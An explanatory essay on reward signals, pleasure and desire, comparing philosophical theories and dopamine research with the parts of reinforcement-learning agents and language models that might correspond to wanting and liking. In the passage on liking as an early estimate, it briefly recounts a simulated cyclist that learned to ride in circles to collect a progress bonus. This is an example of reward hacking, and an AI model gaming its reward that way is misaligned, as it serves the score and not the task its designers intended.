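An ideal Bayesian agent could do better. Suppose it thinks the decoy is equally likely to be worth 1 or to be worth 0.1 with a misleading taste. The taste would be the same in either case, so tasting the decoy doesn't change these probabilities, and its expected value stays at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Suppose also that a weak signal from the gut follows 90% of meals worth 0.1 and 10% of meals worth 1. After one such signal, the probability that the decoy is worth 0.1 rises to 0.9, and its expected value falls to 0.19. But an agent that had never considered that taste could mislead would have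 no such hypothesis to update.

### Disgust at ant larvae

In 2024, John Wentworth and David Lorell independently proposed that reward is evidence of our values. They start with people who think they want something, try it and find it disappointing. People who describe this experience are saying they were wrong about their own values. But if facts about the world don't determine what anyone should value, it is unclear where evidence about values could come from. They suggest that it comes from reward signals.

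The main example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. You try it for the first time, enjoy the taste, and conclude that it is good. Then someone tells you that you are eating ant larvae. You picture them squirming, feel disgusted, and lower your opinion. Someone else tells you that escamoles are very healthy, and your opinion rises again, this time without a new reward signal, because you already valued health and only learned a fact.

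Finally, you think about the disgust itself. You know that you have an automatic aversion to putting insects in your mouth, so you would probably have felt disgusted whether or not the dish conflicted with your values. The disgust is therefore weak evidence of a conflict, and you partly reverse the change it caused. Statisticians call this "explaining away". Wet pavement makes it likely that it has rained, but rain becomes less likely once you learn that someone has been washing a car there. Wentworth and Lorell's view predicts that we treat our feelings this way, and people do sometimes overcome such disgust. That isn't strong support for the view, since someone might also eat escamoles because a desire to be healthy outweighs the disgust.

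In the discussion under *reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, a commenter raised the harder case of a sadist who feels good when hurting people but avoids it because he doesn't want to hurt anyone. Intuitively, the refusal reflects the sadist's values better than the pleasure does. The commenter suggested that the sadist might have two values that trade off against each other. Wentworth and Lorell replied that this was not quite what they meant.

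They could say the sadist has explained the pleasure away as a quirk of the reward system. But the same reasoning would let someone who had learned to despise a group dismiss a moment of pity for them as a soft-hearted reflex. Explaining a feeling away only works if you already know its cause is unrelated to your values, and you can't learn that from reward signals alone.

### What would make an estimate of basic value true?

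The decoy example assumed a basic value of 0.1. For a real food, something would have to determine that number. De Font-Reaulx denies that evidentialism requires objective values in the world. He defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. His example is Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. Kurt's estimates of what is holy can explain everything he does, even if nothing is holy. De Font-Reaulx treats it as a separate question whether anything in the world makes value representations accurate.

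This is a good answer if the aim is to explain behaviour, but it weakens the comparison with perception. A visual illusion can be misleading because there is a real distance for it to misrepresent. If nothing is holy, no signal could be biased about how holy a temple is, because there is no correct amount to compare it with. The convergence result also assumes a true θ*. Without one, Kurt's estimates might still converge, but not to a true value.

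Another problem with the definition is that a hidden quantity can't regulate anyone's motivation directly. Kurt walks to the temple because of his estimate of its holiness, so the definition seems to describe the estimate and not the thing estimated. De Font-Reaulx could reply that basic value is whatever those estimates are about. That is consistent, but we would still need a theory of what they are about.

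In *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx argues that rational agents don't determine the value of an option any more than they determine its weight, and that evolution has plausibly tuned our minds to interpret reward signals in a way that steers us towards what is good for us. If so, saccharin misleads us because it isn't good for us in the way the signal indicates. But evolution favours whatever helps genes to spread, which can conflict with what is good for a person. A strong desire for risky sex, for example, might help spread someone's genes but be bad for them.

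Evidentialism also faces a version of its own objection to nativism. If science and love matter to us only because we expect them to have basic value, they may again seem like means to an end. De Font-Reaulx accepts that nothing has terminal or instrumental value "full stop", and that every motivation aims at expected basic value. This view is less objectionable than the nativist's, because loving someone could itself have basic value and not just be a way to get it. But it still leaves little room for caring about a person for their own sake, without any estimate of value.

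### Sugar, calories or fitness?

Theories based on function could supply the missing standard, but they have trouble settling which of several things a reward signal represents. The taste of sugar produces a reward signal because sweet foods usually contained calories, which helped animals survive and reproduce. The signal might therefore represent sugar, calories or a benefit to fitness, and its accuracy can depend on which. When an overweight person eats a spoonful of sugar, the signal is accurate if it represents sugar or calories, but probably inaccurate if it represents a benefit to fitness. If the same person has saccharin instead, the signal is inaccurate if it represents sugar or calories, but it might be accurate if it represents a benefit to fitness, since avoiding the calories may be healthier.

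In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner describes a persistent tension in theories, like Dretske's, that base a signal's content on an animal's evolutionary or learning history. If the content is whatever the signal has tracked most closely, it is definite, but the signal hardly ever misrepresents anything. If the content is a more distant cause, the signal can be false, but it is hard to justify stopping at that cause rather than another.

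Millikan's emphasis on the receiver makes calories a better candidate than sweetness for what the signal represents, because the systems that control eating succeed when they get usable energy into the body. Fitness would be a poor candidate. Every signal in every animal exists partly because it helped with reproduction, so all of them would represent the same thing. We need the more specific content to explain why this signal makes an animal eat rather than flee.

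Buckner proposes working out what a signal represents by looking forward instead of back. One way would be to look at how an animal corrects its mistakes. The mice that couldn't taste sweetness learned to prefer sugar but not sucralose, so their learning followed energy, which supports the view that the signal represents calories. But in the experiments on processed food, people came to like a drink with moderate energy more than one with more, which would count against that view. The tongue's signal, the gut's signal and the signal the brain forms from both may therefore represent different things.

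### If dopamine carries something else

Shea's argument relies on dopamine carrying a prediction error, which some neuroscientists dispute. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that animals learn mainly by looking back from a reward to what came before it. In this theory, called ANCCR, a burst of dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth learning.

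How often a cue precedes a reward can differ greatly from how often a reward follows the cue. If a bell precedes every meal but only 10% of bells lead to a meal, the backward association is 100% and the forward one is 10%. An animal can work out the forward association by multiplying the backward one by the number of meals per bell, here 0.1.

In one of eleven tests, Jeong and colleagues gave inexperienced mice drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew in every mouse over successive drops, although prediction errors should have shrunk slightly as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they hadn't just been slow to discover that sugar was good. The response was also larger after a longer wait, although prediction errors should be larger when a reward comes sooner than expected.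 In another test, a sound kept triggering a dopamine response long after it had stopped leading to sugar and the mice had stopped licking in anticipation.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, found contrary evidence. They taught mice that one odour led to water 75% of the time, then added extra water. For some mice the extra water came without warning, and for others it followed a different odour. In both groups, the original odour now preceded only half of the rewards, so looking back from reward to odour would not distinguish the groups. But the mice that got water without warning licked less at the original odour, while the other group's licking didn't change. The dopamine response to the odour also fell more in the first group.

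A temporal-difference model can explain this if it includes the time between trials. Unexpected water makes the wait between trials more valuable, so the odour is less of an improvement. Jeong and colleagues had acknowledged that an unusual choice of states might let a temporal-difference model fit their data, but objected that such freedom makes the theory untestable. The worry is fair, but Qian and colleagues also trained neural networks with the temporal-difference rule, and the networks developed similar states without anyone specifying them.

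The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes another experiment that favours prediction errors. In virtual reality, experimenters suddenly moved mice closer to or farther from a reward. Dopamine rose briefly when they moved a mouse forward and fell briefly when they moved it back, which matches the change in value, V(s′) − V(s). According to the article, ANCCR doesn't reproduce this pattern. The article's writer runs the laboratory that did the experiment, and the researchers who proposed ANCCR in 2022 believe that it does reproduce the results.

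The dispute has continued. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested how mice lose a memory. When a tone stopped leading to sugar, mice stopped licking in response to it, but they relearned the link within a few trials once the sugar came back. If they got sugar after a different tone in the meantime, they relearned the first link no faster than they had originally learned it, and 40% never relearned it. This happened even when the other sugar came more than two days after they had stopped responding to the first tone. Suppressing the dopamine response to the other sugar preserved the memory. ANCCR predicts all these results, because a reward without the tone weakens the backward association. The prediction-error models tested couldn't explain the full set. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic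 learning* reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, which retrospective learning can also explain.

In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Mesa (2026) reports evidence for the temporal-difference rule. When researchers stimulated certain cells in the mouse striatum that connect to dopamine neurons, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then slowed down, even in untrained mice. In effect, they subtracted what had just happened from what was happening now, as the rule requires. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that the result doesn't entirely rule it out. Prediction errors still explain the wider range of results, but the memory experiments seriously challenge the existing versions of the theory.

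If ANCCR is right, a dopamine burst represents an event as important enough to look for its cause, not an estimate as too low. Shea's argument would then apply only to signals that do correct estimates. An artificial dopamine burst could still be false, because it could mark a meaningless event as important.

Dopamine may also signal more than reward prediction errors. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine in rats also tracked errors in predicting cues that had no value to them. Such a signal could still represent a prediction as wrong, as Shea holds, but a burst alone wouldn't show that the error was about value. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that brief dopamine signals also drive an animal's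 immediate response to a cue. If so, the directive content of these signals would include "act now" as well as "revise the estimate".

Evidentialism depends less on this dispute because its evidence is the incoming reward signal, o, rather than the prediction error that the brain computes from it. But researchers know less about that signal. The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value. Until researchers know this, they can't test whether the signal is unbiased, even for something as simple as the energy in food.

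## Can pleasure be mistaken about whether desires are being met?

If reward signals are evidence of basic value, it's hard to say when they mislead, because it's hard to say what basic value is. Timothy Schroeder, who proposed the reward theory of desire, offers a more definite standard for when pleasure misleads. He thinks pleasure represents how far people are getting what they want. There is usually a fact about how far they are, so pleasure can be wrong about it.

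### A sense for getting what you want

*Pleasure, Displeasure, and Representation* (Schroeder, 2001) treats pleasure and displeasure as opposite ends of one scale, like warmth and cold. Pleasure represents a rise in how well your desires are satisfied on balance, and displeasure represents a fall. Only desires for things for their own sake count. Schroeder tentatively takes the baseline to be an average over the not-too-recent, not-too-distant past. In *Unexpected pleasure* (2008), he argues that the capacity for pleasure is literally a sense.

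Suppose you get a job you wanted on the day a close friend moves away. If the job adds 5 units of satisfaction and the move removes 3, the net change is +2, so only mild pleasure would be accurate. Now suppose neither event happens, but a drug gives you the pleasure that would fit a change of +5. The net change is 0, so your pleasure represents a large improvement that hasn't occurred.

On this theory, a drug high resembles the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The lines still look unequal after you measure them, and a high still feels good when you know it comes from a drug. According to Leonard Katz's review of Schroeder's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Schroeder also counts pleasure in imagination and memory as misrepresentation. If you enjoy a daydream about winning a prize, your pleasure represents your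 desires as better satisfied, although you have won nothing.

Pleasure might be able to misrepresent even if it isn't a belief, because appearances can be false too. Schroeder notes that his theory echoes Plato's *Philebus*, and Wolfsdorf (2020) uses the Müller-Lyer lines to discuss an argument of Plato's about pleasures that "misappear". People who have measured the lines know they are equal, but the lines still look unequal.

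The comparison with vision isn't perfect, because beliefs can change pleasure even if they can't always remove it. *On Valence* (Carruthers, 2023) cites evidence that wine tastes better to people who expect it to be good, and that pain hurts less when people expect it to hurt less.

A sense that is sometimes wrong can still be informative. Schroeder gives an example he credits to the philosopher William Lycan. You can't decide between two options, so you assign each to one side of a coin and toss it. If you are pleased with the result, you probably wanted that option all along. If you are disappointed and look for an excuse to toss again, you probably prefer the other. This works only if your pleasure usually tracks your desires. Someone who tossed the coin while high might be pleased with either result and learn nothing about which option they prefer.

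### Does the brain's signal fit the theory?

In Schroeder's account, desires act on dopamine cells, whose signal normally causes pleasure in part of the anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain. Katz objects that this signal carries too much other information. Dopamine cells also respond to novelty and uncertainty, and 14% of those in the midbrain fire at unpleasant events such as pain, at least when the animal may be able to control them. To Katz, the signal seems to indicate opportunity or challenge more than satisfied desires.

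Dopamine cells also respond to newly predicted rewards, which is a problem for the coin toss example. Suppose the coin sends you to Rome and you are delighted. You haven't been to Rome yet, so if pleasure represents your desires as already better satisfied, your delight was false even though it revealed your preference. Schroeder could reply that it was still good evidence of your preference, because you wouldn't have felt it unless you wanted to go. He could also broaden the theory so that pleasure represents improved prospects. The pleasure of the daydream would still be an illusion, since imagining a prize doesn't make you more likely to win it.

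Another problem for Schroeder is that rats still liked sugar after losing nearly all the dopamine in part of the forebrain. He holds that all pleasure is conscious, so he could deny that a rat's lip-licking shows pleasure in his sense. But people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many dopamine cells, report normal pleasure from sweet tastes.

Katz's next objection is that some pleasures don't involve a rise. In the 2004 version of the theory, pleasure represents an increase above what the person expected, so a cup of coffee that you fully expect should give you no pleasure. The 2001 baseline handles this case better, because drinking coffee may still be an improvement on the past few hours. But it doesn't explain a lasting good mood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), pleasure most commonly forms the background to a cheerful person's experience.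 If someone's life has gone equally well for years, the average already matches the present level, and there is no rise to represent. Schroeder could call this person's cheerfulness an illusion, but pleasure would then be poor evidence of what anyone wants, because its most common kind would be illusory.

Katz also finds little support for locating all pleasure in one part of the cingulate cortex. The studies Schroeder cites link pleasure to various places, and a 2003 study of people with surgical damage to the cingulate and nearby cortex found unstable feelings, not an absence of feeling. The location matters less to whether pleasure can be mistaken, since another region could represent the same thing. But Katz adds that neuroscientists such as Berridge sometimes place pleasure before reinforcement in the causal chain, whereas Schroeder places it after. If pleasure helps to create our desires,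 it doesn't only represent desires we already have.

### Desire explained by pleasure

Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, reverses Schroeder's order of explanation by explaining desire in terms of pleasure. On his view, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it. An earlier version of this theory used the pleasure you would feel if you believed you had the thing. Smithies' counterexample is Charlotte, who wants to watch an obscure sport only while she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. She would lose interest as soon as she found out, so she would never be pleased to get her wish, but she enjoys the thought of it now.

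The theory also explains why Quinn's man who turns on radios doesn't seem to want them on, since the thought of them being on gives him no pleasure. Smithies treats Berridge's experiments the same way. Rats with extra dopamine will eat food that they seem to find disgusting, but they probably don't enjoy the prospect, so they are motivated to eat it without desiring it.

Smithies and Schroeder disagree about daydreams. Suppose you enjoy imagining that you have left your job and family to live alone in the woods. On Schroeder's theory, your pleasure gives you the illusion that your desires are being met. On Smithies's theory, it shows that you have some desire to live in the woods, but a much stronger desire to stay. Smithies also explains the coin toss differently. The result makes you imagine one option, and the pleasure you take in imagining it is itself a desire for that option, not evidence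 from which you infer one.

Pleasure can hardly misrepresent a desire that it constitutes, so any error must be about something else. Smithies holds that pleasure evaluates its object positively, so that a desire represents what you want as good. Such an evaluation might be wrong, but Smithies doesn't give a standard for what is good. Someone who wants gin might be about to drink gin mixed with gasoline without knowing it. This example doesn't settle whether the evaluation can be wrong, because the person takes pleasure in the thought of gin, and the mistake is their belief about what is in the glass.

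Carruthers also explains desire by pleasure, and he does provide a standard for when pleasure is mistaken. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he says that when you desire something, pleasure is part of how your mind represents it. In *Peter Carruthers's "Human Motives"* (2024), he says that the pleasure of tasting a ripe strawberry represents the taste as good to some degree, and that this goodness is best understood as inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness is roughly how much something helps spread an individual's genes, including the copies relatives carry. Pleasure and desire are both wrong if they represent something as better for fitness than it is.

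The argument in *On Valence* resembles Millikan's theory of signals. Natural selection made certain things pleasant, such as eating when hungry, because they helped our ancestors reproduce. Learning then attaches pleasure to whatever predicts these things. Pleasure therefore carries information about fitness, which is why animals benefit from using it to choose and learn.

Luca Barlassina and Max Hayward hold the rival view that pleasure is a command meaning "more of this!" and displeasure one meaning "less of this!" Commands can't be false, so on their view no pleasure is an illusion. Carruthers objects that people stare at gruesome accidents, when a command to have less of the experience should make them look away. Curiosity could overpower the command, though, so this objection isn't decisive. Carruthers has a better argument that pleasure must at least carry information about value, whether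 or not it also commands.

Fitness seemed too general to be what the taste of sugar represents, but it is a better candidate for what pleasure represents. Carruthers thinks animals use pleasure and displeasure to compare very different things, such as honey and bee stings, so these states need to represent something common to both. But judging pleasure by fitness, as he does, makes many ordinary pleasures inaccurate. Sex with contraception can be as pleasant as sex without it, so the pleasure overstates the benefit to the couple's genes. Learning this would give most couples no reason to stop.

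### Liking as an early estimate

An animal needs nutrients, but its gut takes time to detect whether a meal contained any. By then the animal has done many other things, so it's hard to learn which of them led to the nutrients. Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that liking, such as the pleasure of a sweet taste, helps by providing an immediate estimate of the food's long-run value, which later signals from the gut can override.

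One way to build such a guess into the learning rule would be to add a bonus for sweetness, but bonuses can have unintended effects. In a well-known case, programmers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in tiny circles because riding away cost it nothing. Andrew Ng and colleagues proposed a safer method called potential-based shaping. Each state gets a number Φ(s), its potential, which is a guess at the reward to come from there. The agent then learns from

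r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

instead of r alone. Moving to a promising state brings a bonus, and leaving it takes the bonus back. Over two steps, with the second discounted as usual, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle state's potential cancels, and over any number of steps, so do the potentials of all the states between the first and last. If the potential is 0 at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term doesn't depend on what the agent does after s₀, so it can't change which policy is best, even if the guesses are bad.

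Suppose an animal sees a food, tastes its sweetness, and later digests it. Digestion brings a reward of 1 for sugar and 0 for a calorie-free sweetener. The discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. The potential is 1 from the taste until digestion and 0 otherwise. Tasting the food therefore adds 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 to the reward, and digesting it adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The table shows the value the animal learns to assign to the sight of each food.

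| Meals eaten | Sugar, no shaping | Sugar, with shaping | Sweetener, with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.675 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.788 | 0.338 |
| 5 | 0.731 | 0.872 | 0.141 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.899 | 0.009 |

Shaping gives the animal a useful estimate of sugar's value after one meal, and the estimate still approaches the correct value of 0.9. The sweetener's estimated value starts just as high but then falls towards 0. If sweetness brought a bonus of 0.9 with nothing subtracted at digestion, the sweetener's value would settle at 0.9. The animal would then prefer it to a bland food whose reward of 0.8 at digestion gives it a value on sight of only 0.72.

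Dayan simulated a similar case, without discounting, and got the same rise and fall for a sweet flavour with no nutrients, but knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction. One study provides some indirect support. It found that sucralose and sugar released the same amount of dopamine in the ventral striatum, as expected if sweetness brings an early bonus. But findings conflict on which pathways carry the gut's later signal.

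The correction also depends on connecting each taste with its own result. When experimenters gave animals nutritious and non-nutritious pellets less than two minutes apart, the animals often failed to do this. This might help explain why people who have diet drinks with meals keep enjoying and buying them, since they could be associating the meal's calories with the drink.

Potential-based shaping protects the agent from errors in the potential Φ but not from errors in the reward r. Dayan suggests that the gut's signal may also be an estimate, because nothing in the environment comes labelled as rewarding. Evolution may have given animals a potential that estimates something like expected lifetime from the state of the body. The gut's signal could then be wrong about nutrients that shorten an overfed animal's life, just as the tongue's signal is wrong about a sweetener.

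### The same sweetener on each account

Suppose a hungry person drinks water sweetened with sucralose and enjoys it. On Schroeder's theory, the pleasure is false if the person ultimately desires bodily balance, as Schroeder thinks, but accurate if the person just wanted something sweet, as Katz would allow. Smithies holds that enjoying the thought of the drink makes it true that the person wants it, even though it has no calories. On Carruthers's view, the pleasure is probably too strong, but it has some basis because water has some value to the body.

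On Dayan's account, the sweet taste leads the brain to expect nutrients that never come. The brain can learn from this, but it mainly learns a new value for the drink. In the table, the value of seeing the sweetener falls almost to 0 while the potential of the sweet taste stays at 1. The evidence Dayan reviews fits this pattern, because learning about a food's nutrients changes how much animals want it far more than how much they like its flavour. So the taste may remain an illusion, like the Müller-Lyer lines, even after the animal has learned not to seek it out.

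## What in an artificial agent corresponds to reward, wanting and liking?

Researchers can tell that a rat likes sugar from its face, and that it wants sugar from how hard it works to get it. A learning program gives neither sign, so anyone who thinks it wants or likes something has to point to a part of it that works like wanting or liking does in the rat. Which parts it has depends on how programmers built it.

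### Action values, actors and critics

Some agents learn a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a). It estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and then updates that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next state, and the part in brackets is a prediction error. Most tasks have too many states to list in a table, so a deep Q-network (DQN) uses a neural network to produce the estimates.

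Suppose a robot can either press a button, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the trial, or wait, which gives nothing. As with the mouse's tone, three rewards raise the value of pressing to 0.875. If the programmers then stop the training and disconnect the button, the robot will keep pressing because its estimate can no longer fall, whereas a mouse would learn to stop. The robot uses this estimate, Q, both to predict reward and to choose its action, so it can't want something more than it expects to be rewarded for it.

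Other agents divide these jobs between two parts. A critic estimates the value of each state, V(s), and an actor holds the policy, π(a | s), which is the probability of each action. The prediction error δ updates the critic by the usual rule for V(s), and it also updates the actor:

θ ← θ + βδ∇ln π(a | s)

The symbol θ now stands for the actor's adjustable numbers, and β is the actor's learning rate. ∇ln π(a | s) is the direction in which to change those numbers to make the action just taken more likely. A positive error therefore makes the action more likely next time, and a negative error makes it less likely. After training, programmers can delete the critic without changing the actor's behavior.

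A language model is a network that writes text one small piece at a time. It first learns to predict human writing. Then, in reinforcement training, it writes answers that a person, a program or a reward model scores. Some methods train a critic to estimate the score from an unfinished answer. Others have the model answer the same question several times and compare each score with the average. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25. The first answer is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it, so the algorithm makes the first more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to those differences.

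*The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes David Silver and Richard Sutton, who write that training on human feedback "side-stepped the need for value functions". That is too sweeping, because some of these methods do train a value function, called a critic, but users of the finished model normally get only the network that writes the text.

| Agent | Where reward enters | What stores learned value | What selects the action | What remains after training |
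|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | The update to Q | Q | The rule "take the highest Q" | Q and the rule |
| Actor and critic | The error δ, which updates both parts | The critic | The actor | The actor, and the critic if anyone keeps it |
| Language model | The update to the network, after a scored answer | A critic during training, if there is one | The network that writes the text | That network |

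### Is the critic liking?

Campero's (2024) *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* lists 13 conditions that researchers have linked to experiences that feel good or bad. In one, taken from Holton and Berridge's chapter on addiction, liking is a critic that judges how good something is, and wanting is an actor that regulates how much of it the animal consumes. Campero presents this as one way a system could have such experiences, not as a requirement.

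This match is attractive because an actor can keep pursuing something the critic no longer values. Suppose the critic values the robot's situation at 1, the actor strongly favours the button, and the button stops working. If the critic's learning rate is 0.5, the errors are −1, −0.5, −0.25 and so on, which add up to −2. If the actor's learning rate is 0.1, its preference for the button falls by at most 0.2. Once the critic's estimate reaches 0, there are no more errors to lower the preference. The actor may therefore keep choosing the button, at least until it happens to try something better.

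This looks more like a habit than like the wanting Berridge describes, which can make an animal find new ways to reach a goal. The critic's estimate also has the wrong timing for liking. It is high when the mouse hears the tone that predicts cheese, then drops to 0 when the cheese arrives and the trial ends, because no further reward is due. A rat, by contrast, licks its lips when the sugar reaches its tongue. Campero notes that liking is often tied to immediate sensation and wanting to long-run consequences, which fits poorly with treating the critic's long-run estimate as liking. Dayan's account of liking as an early guess at long-run value would reduce the conflict, but it adds a signal that an ordinary critic doesn't have.

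The salt experiment is a problem for matching the actor to wanting. Rats that suddenly needed salt wanted it before they received any new reward. An ordinary actor changes only through updates, and it has no equivalent of κ, the bodily state in the model of incentive salience, to rescale its preferences at once. Programmers could give a robot its battery level as an input, and the robot could learn to prefer the charger when the battery was low. But it would normally have to experience a low battery during training, whereas the rats had never been short of salt.

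### Is the incoming reward liking?

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, instead suggests that perhaps the incoming reward r produces liking when it becomes conscious, the agent's inclinations to act produce wanting, and δ only drives learning. Tomasik points out that most of the pleasure of a reward comes from consuming it rather than from the cue, which fits r better than δ.

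Tomasik adds that learning and liking depend on different brain regions. Theorists often place the critic in the ventral striatum, while the ventral pallidum contains hotspots for liking. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the ventral striatum also contains a hotspot, in the nucleus accumbens.

The size of r can be arbitrary, which is a problem for this match. In *Qualia Optimization*, Thomas asks what would follow if the quality of an agent's experience equalled the reward it received. A programmer could add 100 to every reward and subtract 100 wherever the learning rule uses it. The agent would learn and do exactly the same things, but on that assumption its experience would be far better. The programmer could even get this result by reinterpreting the computer's memory, since the same eight bits can stand for 164, −36 or 37 under different conventions.

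You could object that the added 100 isn't really reward, since the agent never uses it. Thomas asks how to make such objections rigorous. Using prediction errors instead doesn't solve the problem, because a programmer can also add a constant to δ and remove it before each update. A rat's reactions are less arbitrary, because licking and gaping are different movements that can't be swapped by relabelling a number.

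Thomas finds that a measure based on how much training strengthens the agent's behaviour is unaffected by this kind of relabelling, although it isn't clear how to define reinforcement for every agent. *Wanting vs. Liking Revisited* proposes a similar match, in which liking is how positive reinforcement feels from the inside and wanting is how motivation feels, but warns that formal research doesn't take this view. The proposal, like Schroeder's 2004 theory, doesn't easily explain the pleasure of an expected cup of coffee, which produces no prediction error and so no further reinforcement.

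### Does a network see its reward?

The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that reward in reinforcement learning is normally used to change the agent, and is not something the agent receives. Everyday descriptions instead have the programmer rewarding the agent much as an owner gives a dog a biscuit. In practice, the network takes a series of actions, and a separate program then calculates how good they were and alters the network to make the better actions more likely. The number itself never enters the network, which is left slightly changed, with no memory of what came before.

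The essay compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding only those that do. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, even though no dog ever got a biscuit. An earlier essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, suggests replacing "reward" with "cognition-updater" for a similar reason.

Training usually adjusts one network repeatedly instead of choosing among many, so the breeding comparison is a little misleading. In that respect, training resembles learning in a single animal, whose brain also changes after the event. The important difference is that the mouse tastes the cheese as well as learning from it. A network can see things that go with reward, such as a game's score on the screen, but it would learn from r even if it could see none of them.

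If r never reaches the network, the network can't like anything by receiving it, which is a serious problem for the idea that r is liking. Tomasik asks which parts of the code are the agent and which are its environment, and could count the training program as part of the agent. But the liking would then belong to a system that no longer exists once training ends.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, accepts the argument for one kind of case, in which a network processes an input in a single pass and a program updates the network afterwards. The reward makes no difference to how the network processed that input, so it can't have caused the network to have a good or bad experience of the input. Butlin notes that this assumes any experience would have to occur during the pass.

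To see what else might count, Butlin sets out conditions for an experience that feels good or bad. It must pick out something present or imagined, such as an action, a situation or an object, and motivate behaviour that amounts to a judgement of that thing. For example, touching a bruise feels bad and makes you stop, while a beautiful view feels good and makes you want to see it again. If past conditioning alone makes you turn left at a junction, you haven't judged the junction good or bad. Butlin tentatively adds that the experience feeds into further thought rather than causing actions directly. The experience must also be conscious, which these conditions can't establish.

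Some artificial agents meet more of these conditions than others. In algorithm distillation, a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, receives a record of past observations, actions and rewards as input. It can connect a reward with what led to it and act differently as a result.

AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, has a value network that evaluates positions it might reach later. During play, these evaluations make moves towards good positions more likely, without any reward or learning. Because this critic still affects play after training, it is a better candidate for liking than a critic that programmers can delete after training. But it evaluates positions in advance, and the rules determine who won when the game ends, so it still doesn't respond to getting what it predicted.

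Butlin thinks a DQN's action values are more like feelings of motivation, because they result from weighing up the actions and are not something the network then reasons about. So the DQN may have something like wanting but nothing like liking. Butlin concludes that many evaluative states in AI systems remain candidates for valenced experience, and that an agent can have these states outside training.

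### Estimates of success in language models

A finished language model usually has no separate critic, but it might develop something similar inside its network. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity just after a question whether the model would answer correctly. When they removed most of the probe's inputs, leaving fewer than 1% of the units in a layer, it predicted about as well as it had with all of them. They call the remaining units "value neurons".

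The predictions are only modestly accurate. Across four models and two tests, a question the model got right received a higher prediction than one it got wrong 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and predicting from the question's length alone gave 62%.

Switching off the top 1% of value neurons had a much larger effect. In one model, switching them off in a single early layer reduced accuracy on maths problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, whereas switching off random neurons left it at 74.6%. In one of these early layers, switching off the value neurons had little effect on the recall of facts. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that many of these neurons may just be unusually active. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that reasoning depends on these neurons, but not that it depends on an estimate of value.

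They also looked for prediction errors. They had the model finish an answer many times from the end of each paragraph and counted how often it was correct. If a paragraph raises the success rate from 30% to 80%, the prediction error is 0.5, ignoring discounting. A small set of units, which they call "dopamine neurons", tracked these errors when they were large. One unit peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. When a program used this signal to choose among four possible next paragraphs, average accuracy was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for random choice.

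The analogy with dopamine is limited. A dopamine burst helps the animal learn, but a trained model's weights don't change as it answers. The researchers also chose what counts as the "reward", a correct answer, and the model doesn't receive it at this stage. These units are evidence that a model can estimate whether it will succeed, which is different from wanting or liking success.

### Preferences and emotions in language models

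In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, including Butlin, studied something closer to wanting. They repeatedly offered a model two tasks, recorded which it carried out, and used these choices to score each task. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's internal activity. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

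The probe defines a direction in the model's activity, which Gilg and colleagues call a preference vector. When they added this vector to Gemma's activity on one task and subtracted it on the other, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs reduced that chance to about 1%, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. This is strong evidence that the direction helps control Gemma's choices.

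The vector also responds to changed circumstances without any training. If the prompt describes the model as adoring cheese, tasks about cheese score higher on the vector, and the size of the shift closely predicts the change in the model's choices. This is the nearest parallel here to the rats that suddenly wanted salt, though a sentence in a prompt is a very different cause from a bodily need.

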